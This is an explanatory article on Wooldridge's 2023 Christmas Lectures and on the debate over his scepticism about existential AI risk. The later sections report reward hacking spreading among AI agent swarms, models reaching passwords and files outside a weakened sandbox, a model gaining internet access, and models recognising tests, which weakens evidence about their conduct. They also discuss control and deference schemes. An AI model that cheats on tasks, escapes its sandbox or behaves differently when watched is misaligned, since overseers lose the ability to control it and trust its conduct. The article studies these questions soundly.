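The Royal Institution had hinted at deepfake guests "who are not quite what they seem" when it announced the series. In the third lecture, Wooldridge demonstrated deepfakes and asked whether people can still trust their eyes. His guests included Alisa Patotskaya of Immersive Fox, a company that makes videos with AI-generated presenters, and Hassan Ugail of the University of Bradford, who studies face recognition. Bradford Literature Festival's *AI Fighting Crime* credits Ugail with a role in unmasking the Russian spies behind the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. Bakir also advised the production team on deepfakes.

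One common method of swapping faces uses a neural network to reduce a picture of a face to a short list of numbers, which capture features such as the expression and the angle of the head. A second network learns to rebuild Anna's face from these numbers, and a third learns to rebuild Ben's. Because the first network processes both people's pictures, a smile produces similar numbers for either of them. To make the fake, a programmer feeds in a video of Anna smiling but rebuilds each frame with Ben's network, so that Ben appears to smile as Anna did.

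In January 2024, a few weeks after the broadcast, criminals used deepfakes to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. An employee in Hong Kong transferred the money after joining a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like senior colleagues. The tools have since become much easier to use. In 2025 Google released Veo 3, which generates short videos with matching speech from a written description, so a forger no longer needs footage of an actor.

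Looking closely at the picture is therefore a poor way to spot a deepfake. Odd blinking and misshapen hands were useful clues for a while, but developers keep removing such faults. It is safer to find out who published a video and whether anyone else recorded the same event, or, when a colleague asks for money, to ring them back on a known number. Once everybody knows about deepfakes, a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as a fake.

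### Superintelligence and weapons

The lecture also covered the hopeful possibility that superintelligent AI might find radical solutions to problems as large as climate change. AlphaFold is an encouraging precedent, since it solved a problem biologists had worked on for decades. AI might find a better battery material in a similar way. But much of the delay in acting on climate change comes from disagreement over who should pay and who should give up what, and people would still have to accept even a brilliant plan.

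One way around this would be to hand over the decisions as well, and the next question in the Royal Institution's summary is what people should let AI control. Stuart Russell, the last contributor listed, has written and spoken about that question for years. *Stuart Russell* (2021), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he leads at Berkeley, notes that he was the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, a yearly radio series. He argues that machines pursuing badly chosen goals could escape human control. The Royal Institution credits him without describing his part, so the credit does not show whether he made this argument to the children.

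Wooldridge asked whether AI in charge of weapons could start a war by accident and so threaten human survival. This would not take superintelligence. A warning program that checked the sky for missiles once a minute and gave a false alarm only once in 10,000 checks would raise about one false alarm a week, since a week has 10,080 minutes. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. If a program had been in charge of retaliation, there might have been nobody to doubt the report.

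Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, was the guest best placed to discuss this. According to The Alan Turing Institute, she studies the ethics of military AI and is vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Some months before the lecture, she appeared in Channel 4 News' *AI warfare ‘more likely’ to make battlefield mistakes* (2023). In 2025 a British defence review proposed using AI and autonomy to help make the armed forces "ten times more lethal". Schwarz responded with an article in which she argues that the plan endangers the military's ethical and legal integrity. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* introduces the article.

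### Kicking a robot dog

Wooldridge also asked the audience how they felt about kicking a robot dog. Engineers kick walking robots to test their balance, and videos of this have upset many viewers. One guest, Maurice Fallon of the Oxford Robotics Institute, works on four-legged robots. Another, Kate Devlin of King's College London, studies how people interact with and react to technologies, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 57* (2023).

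Before the lectures, Wooldridge told BBC Science Focus that he swears at his spreadsheet most days and sees nothing wrong with that or with swearing at ChatGPT. But he thought most people would be uncomfortable abusing a robot with a human-like head and eyes, because it comes closer to abusing a person. On this view, the robot does not suffer, but the person abusing it may get used to cruelty. The reward in a reinforcement learning program is only a number in a formula, unlike the treats that Freya, the dog in the second lecture, enjoyed.

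Some people doubt that this settles the matter. A brain can also look like mere machinery when described cell by cell, and scientists have no agreed test for whether a system has feelings. A machine's appearance is certainly a bad guide to whether it has feelings. A robot dog with very simple software gets more sympathy than a far more capable program without a body, only because it stumbles like an animal.

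The series ended with the question of whether AI can ever truly be like us or whether humans are unique. In *Can machines ever be like us?* (2023), a Guardian podcast released ten days before the broadcast, the science correspondent Nicola Davis had also asked Wooldridge what makes human intelligence unique. The answer depends on what "like us" means. If it means doing what people do, machines have for years been gaining abilities that only humans used to have, and they can already hold a convincing conversation. If it means having experiences, a language model can describe cold water without ever having felt any. Perla Maiolino, another of the Oxford guests, works on robots with a sense of touch, but even a machine with a body might register cold without feeling it.

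### Viewers and schools

The three lectures reached 1.6 million viewers on television and iPlayer in their first month, according to the Royal Institution's *Impact report 2023-24* (2024), and were BBC Four's second-most watched factual programme of the year. The often-repeated figure of 3 million a year is for views of the Christmas Lectures in general, not individual viewers. The two figures are compatible, since 1.6 million people watching two lectures each would produce 3.2 million views.

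For a small channel this was a good result. informitv's *Christmas television viewing decline continues* (2024) put the largest audience on Christmas Day at 7.66 million, for the BBC One drama *Call the Midwife*, and only 2.68 million of them watched it as it was broadcast. Viewers abroad watched the lectures on YouTube, but the Royal Institution gives only a total for its whole channel, 46 million views in the year. It also had to re-upload the second lecture because the picture sometimes froze, so the new copy's view count excludes views of the original.

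The Royal Institution's *Resources for teachers from the 2023 CHRISTMAS LECTURES* describes two "youth summits" at which students aged 16 to 18 discussed AI and contributed ideas for the scripts. In December, schoolchildren filled the London theatre while others watched the live streams. The University of Edinburgh's *Royal Institution Christmas Lecture livestream* offered the first stream free to 11- to 17-year-olds who came with an adult. Jodrell Bank, the University of Manchester's observatory in Cheshire, charged £7 for the third. Teachers could use activity sheets and videos.

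The best record of what pupils thought about AI comes from I'm a Scientist, which runs online conversations between schools and researchers. The Royal Institution commissioned it to hold a series of text chats about AI from 8 January to 9 February 2024. 714 students from 23 schools logged in, and 36 scientists took part. According to Bangor University, Bakir also took part. The schools booked 52 chats, 40 of which took place, and the students and scientists wrote 8,871 lines. Of the students who actively took part, 79% came from schools the organisers prioritise, such as those in deprived areas.

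Many of their questions were practical, such as what happens to the information people type into ChatGPT, which jobs use AI most and whether poorer countries can use it as much as rich ones. One pupil asked a cancer researcher whether AI does most of the work, and the researcher replied that doctors and chemists still do. Fraser Smith, who uses machine learning to study the brain and won the students' vote for best scientist, recalled questions about whether AI could have emotions or consciousness. Similar questions came up at the end of the third lecture.

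A teacher from Derby wrote that the group had "learnt loads", but the organisers chose which comments to publish and did not test what anyone had learned. The chats reached about one student for every 2,200 broadcast viewers.

### Press, guests and sponsors

Most of the press attention came before the broadcast, in interviews such as those in BBC Science Focus and The Guardian. Independent reviews are hard to find. Smith recommended the lectures on the AI research website AIhub and described the hands-on demonstrations, but did not judge their accuracy. Much of the published praise came from organisations that had taken part. King's College London, for example, quoted its chemist Rivka Isaacson, who called her appearance a "huge honour" and said audiences' questions help her think in new ways.

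In a University of Oxford case study, Wooldridge said he had received positive feedback from colleagues, students and strangers. The case study's editor drafted it with the help of ChatGPT. Wooldridge was proud of slipping in a reference to a 1980s film, which amused people on social media. Preparing the lectures took him most of the year. The team rewrote the scripts up to the day of filming, and some demonstrations relied on a 12-year-old he had never met.

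A BBC Four viewer who watched with children found the lectures well explained and was pleased to see so many women in science and technology. Six of the ten contributors to the third lecture were women.

Technology companies were represented in all three lectures. The Royal Institution credits Justin Grayston of Google and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant of the language model company Cohere in the first, DeepMind and Sony AI were represented in the second, and Oxa and Immersive Fox in the third. The Royal Institution also lists Google among its major supporters, along with CGI, the lectures' title partner. CGI later published an interview in which its head of AI asked Wooldridge about investment, safety and regulation. There is no sign that either Google or CGI influenced the scripts, but both stood to benefit if the public felt comfortable with AI.

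Academics who study the harms of AI appeared mainly in the third lecture, which featured Bakir, Schwarz and Devlin, so viewers who watched only the first two saw mostly what the technology could do. The series may have left out one planned subject, machines that act as people's bosses at work. The Royal Institution promised a discussion of it when announcing the series, but its summaries of the three lectures do not mention it, and the guests it credits for the third include no trade unionist.

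The series included people who take the risk of extinction seriously. At least two contributors, Russell and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, had signed the extinction statement that May. But Wooldridge, who had not signed it, wrote and presented the lectures.

In 2025 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, awarded Wooldridge its Michael Faraday Prize for communicating science to the public, and he gave the prize lecture in 2026.

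## Wooldridge's case against existential-risk stories, and the replies

Wooldridge doubted stories of an AI takeover well before ChatGPT appeared. His 2020 book *The Road to Conscious Machines* has a chapter titled "The Singularity Is Bullshit". The singularity is the supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that people lose control of events. He expressed the same view in interviews around the time of the Christmas Lectures, and he defended the chapter title in a March 2025 interview with Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*. In his Faraday Prize Lecture of February 2026, he described how different current AI is from the rational machines people once expected.

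In 2023 Wooldridge told Fox News that he did not discount existential concerns about AI, but would take them really seriously only if someone described a plausible scenario. He did not count "It might be cleverer than us" as one. He was losing sleep over the war in Ukraine, which he thought had brought nuclear war closer than at any time in 40 years, and over climate change and populist politics.

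These remarks probably explain why he signed neither of the open letters of 2023. The extinction statement ranked AI with nuclear war, but Wooldridge considered nuclear war a real and growing danger and the threat from AI speculative. The pause letter was closer to his worries because it mentioned propaganda. But it also warned of nonhuman minds that might replace people, and Wooldridge did not think programs like ChatGPT had minds.

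### Runaway self-improvement

I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, as Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) recounts. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. Its successor would be an even better designer, and so on.

Wooldridge told Bi that this was "deeply implausible". *Michael Wooldridge* (2021), a short reader's note on the 2020 book, summarises his reason. People who predict the singularity extrapolate from Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but the real limit on AI is software, which improves much more slowly.

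That reason has not held up, because software has improved faster than hardware. A doubling every two years is a gain of about 41% a year, whereas Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that better algorithms make AI about six times more efficient each year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do.

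AI now does some of the research as well. For *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, which a separate coding program ran, and drew conclusions. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each problem. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's records of how well its models predict unseen text. It calculated that the models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before.

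This is not yet a runaway process, and research has slow parts that AI cannot eliminate. Suppose a project takes ten weeks of programming and ten weeks of experiments. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project shrinks from 20 weeks to 11, so it is less than twice as fast overall. Even instant programming would leave ten weeks of experiments. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern in software development. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and chip factories take years to build.

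Wooldridge may be right that there will be no explosion, but progress could still become dangerous. If AI makes research only three or four times faster, the people who test new systems for safety could fall behind.

### Goals without a mind

*With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?* (Evans, 2023) is an interview with Wooldridge that Elsevier, which publishes the journal he edits, released two days after filming of the lectures began. As in his December talk, Wooldridge denied that ChatGPT has a mind. He admitted that everyone, himself included, uses words like "wants" for convenience, but warned that such words lead people to read too much into the machine.

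Stuart Russell's argument does not depend on the machine having a mind. In his Reith Lectures, which Prospect reviewed, Russell said that if people give a superintelligent machine the wrong objective, "we create a conflict that we are bound to lose". The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan gave Prospect the example of a company that tells a program to sell more IVF treatment. The program finds that encouraging people to put off having children raises sales, because some of them will then need IVF. Rahwan said only a very villainous person would think of that, but the program needs only a sales target and a way of finding out what raises sales. Sony's racing program needed its penalties for the same reason.

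The psychologist Steven Pinker finds such stories illogical. He says they assume that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and that a machine able to rearrange atoms would not realize that nobody wanted to become a paperclip. Whether his first point holds depends on how carefully companies behave under competition. His second point confuses understanding what people want with aiming for it. A tobacco company may understand that smokers want to live and still aim to sell cigarettes, and a program could predict exactly what people would object to without having been trained to avoid it.

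Russell's remedy is to leave the machine unsure of its objective. It should try to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. Suppose a household robot calculates a 70% chance that its owner would value a plan at +10 and a 30% chance that the owner would value it at −20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

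If it asks first, and the owner stops the bad plan, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the uncertain robot does better by letting its owner interfere. A robot that was certain of the +10 would expect no gain from asking. The scheme works only if the robot's doubts are accurate and the owner can recognise a bad plan, which becomes harder as plans grow more complicated.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, used to argue, much as Wooldridge does, that an AI without wants could not want to kill people. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he counts this among the arguments that occur to people when they first consider the subject, and says others worked out answers to them long ago. He remains unsure how worried to be.

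Experiments in Wooldridge's own speciality now provide evidence of goals going wrong in language models. He told Evans that models might correct one another's errors, with one writing and another criticising until they agreed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The agents could cheat to get credit for a task without doing it properly. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The agents didn't need minds to learn to cheat, and putting several together made the problem worse.

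### Rational intelligence and the proofs of 2026

Wooldridge's Faraday Prize lecture was titled "This Is Not the AI We Were Promised". According to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he called current systems "quite marvellously weird" and said that the talk was not a critique of AI. He contrasted language models, which match patterns in vast amounts of data, with what he called algorithmic intelligence, in which a computer finds a precise, reliable answer to a well-defined problem. A satnav, for example, compares routes by a fixed rule and always gives the same answer for the same map and traffic, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same question.

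He also found the models poor at revising their beliefs. If someone mentions that a meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, a rational assistant changes everything that depended on Tuesday, such as the train booking. A model may acknowledge the change and then recommend a Tuesday train. Finally, the models have no body and little awareness of time or the state of the world. The Royal Society's advance summary, *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026), was harsher, calling them "hopelessly inconsistent" and "comically suggestible", with no sense of the limits of their knowledge.

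Chatbot users will recognise all of this, although people make such mistakes too. In its review of Wooldridge's 2020 book, Physics World wrongly called him a professor at Cambridge. An early language model had generated a similar false claim, that he was a Cambridge undergraduate.

Mathematics is a severe test of the claim because a single contradiction ruins a proof. In September 2026, seven months after the lecture, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reported that in December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Proof-checking software confirmed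 both results. Pattern matching can therefore produce long chains of exact reasoning that no human had found.

The way AI achieved such results partly supports Wooldridge's distinction. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The model proposes proofs, which are often wrong, and a proof checker rejects the ones that fail. The checker is a good example of algorithmic intelligence. Progress is slower where no such checker exists, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between tasks with verifiable answers and open-ended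 ones.

Unreliable systems can still be dangerous. A program that breaks into a computer on one attempt in ten, and can make 22 attempts unnoticed, has a 90% chance of getting in at least once. The computer's response also shows the program whether it has succeeded.

### The demand for a plausible scenario

Wooldridge told Evans that nobody had ever given him a plausible scenario for how AI might be an existential risk. He said that anyone who looked under the hood of ChatGPT would understand that it was not going to crawl out of the computer and take over.

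Others have since tried to supply scenarios. In a paper that Gowers discusses, the mathematicians Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman classified the ways AI might kill everyone and gave examples of each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) sets out at length the view that smarter-than-human AI will cause an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds it this decade. The two sides disagree about whether such accounts are plausible.

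In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that sceptics put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Emergency doctors treat a patient with chest pain before they have proof of a heart attack, and they accept many false alarms because missing one real case is so harmful. The worse the possible outcome, the less evidence people should need to take it seriously and the more they should need to dismiss it. Price was criticising an editorial in *Nature*, not Wooldridge, but the argument applies to anyone who will not take the risk seriously until someone has described exactly how it would happen. People who warn of the risk still need to give reasons, since otherwise any imagined disaster would have to be taken seriously.

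In the scenario from the third lecture, AI in charge of weapons starts a war by accident, so people could avoid the danger by keeping AI away from anything lethal. It was easier to believe this would work in 2023, when most people used AI by typing questions into a chat window. Agents now write and run programs, and search the internet for hours without supervision, so they may gain access to things nobody meant to give them.

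OpenAI met a mild case of this problem in 2026, when a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its most advanced models now train without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anthropic tested how often its models used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer. Help Net Security (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and the later Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Training can evidently reduce such behaviour greatly. However, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be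 in a test in 96% of cases, so its good conduct in tests is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is the most useful evidence on Wooldridge's claim. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, to be low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it based that guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

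METR and Wooldridge therefore agree that current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but for different reasons. Wooldridge bases his view on what kind of thing a language model is, which would also apply to its successors, while METR's reason weakens as models become more capable. Examining the models' inner workings does not settle the matter either. Wooldridge himself told Evans that researchers do not understand exactly why these tools go wrong or what their capabilities are. His Oxford colleagues Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, consider better ways of measuring the safety of advanced AI an urgent need.

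Much of the actual harm from AI still fits Wooldridge's picture of people using it to do bad things. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents in autumn 2026, according to CyberScoop (2026), and people chose the targets. Nobody has shown how a model that reaches a forbidden file would go on to kill everyone, and the steps in between remain a matter of argument.

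### Does the subject crowd out present harms?

Wooldridge has said in several interviews that existential risk sucks all the oxygen out of the room, a phrase he borrowed from a colleague. The complaint dates back at least to his 2020 book, *The Road to Conscious Machines*. The publisher's description, reproduced on the bookseller Księgarnia PWN's website, says the book shows how hype distracts people from algorithmic bias and fake news.

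The harms Wooldridge has in mind are serious. He told Evans about a teenager who is too embarrassed to see a doctor, asks a chatbot about worrying symptoms and gets bad advice. Responsible companies try to block such questions, but users can easily get around the blocks, and other companies will not bother. "People will die as a consequence", he said. He also worried about disinformation tailored to each voter, much like the micro-targeting that Bakir described. In a Guardian interview that Fox News quoted, he described software that reads employees' emails, gives them constant feedback and might decide whom to sack. Early versions already existed, and he found them "very, very disturbing".

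*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about AI's immediate harms. The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about present harms and a third about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them uniform. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

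The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their rating of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows the headlines' effect on views of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. The last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

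| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| They would matter | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| They would matter | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

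The only result that favours Wooldridge is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurement with more people. The clearest effect, which went against him, was that participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

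But Wooldridge's complaint was mostly about what gets discussed and regulated, which a survey of this kind does not measure. The participants read a few headlines and answered questions straight afterwards. They could worry about as many things as they liked, whereas ministers have limited time and research funds have limited money. Price concedes that choices about time and money are unavoidable, but argues that the same regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk and would do better to consider them together.

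In 2023 Wooldridge became specialist adviser to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. They considered catastrophic risks less likely but could not rule them out.

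### Frankenstein and a multiplication

Bi asked why the story of runaway AI had gained such a following. Wooldridge compared it to *Frankenstein*, in which a scientist gives life to a creature that turns on him, and to a parent's fear of being attacked by a child. Such an old and powerful story is easy to believe, which is a fair reason for caution but doesn't settle whether it is true. Old stories can describe real dangers, as tales of plague did long before anyone understood infection. Bi compared people who worry about AI to Christians awaiting the apocalypse, but added that he was not claiming there was no risk.

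The story may also be less attractive than Wooldridge supposes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public involvement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Messages about jobs and mental health do more to raise concern. While a good story can lead people to believe in a danger, wishful thinking can just as easily lead them to dismiss it. Gowers admits that he put off reading about the subject because he feared it would give him moral duties he did not want.

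Wooldridge also described a more calculating reason for concern. Most people accept that a takeover is not very plausible, he told Bi, but it would be the worst thing ever, and multiplying a low probability by an enormous loss gives a result that seems to demand attention. With a probability of 0.1% and a world population of 8 billion, the sum is

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

Gowers uses the same figures slightly differently, calculating that mathematicians would save over eight million lives on average if they could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

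The sum shows that a small chance of losing everyone can matter as much as a certain disaster on the scale of a world war. The eight million deaths are an average rather than a prediction, since nobody would die in 999 cases out of 1,000 and everybody would die in the other. The 0.1% probability is an assumption. If it were one in a billion, the same multiplication would give eight deaths, and making a few road junctions safer would be a better investment. The sum also leaves out whether a particular remedy would work and what people would lose if that remedy delayed useful medicines.

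Philosophers call the abuse of such sums Pascal's mugging. A stranger who threatens a big enough disaster can demand anything, because some loss is always large enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Price accepts the objection in principle but denies that it applies to AI, since worried experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers whose median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome such as extinction if AI reaches human-level intelligence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. CBS News reported that Russell, defending a 2025 statement on superintelligence that he had signed, told critics that the technology's own developers give it a significant chance of causing extinction. *Big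 Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported a further warning from Russell on 18 February 2026, the day of Wooldridge's prize lecture.

All these figures are judgements that nobody can check against a record of past cases. Price recalls how far such judgements can differ, even among people who know a machine well. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked the agency's engineers, they estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.
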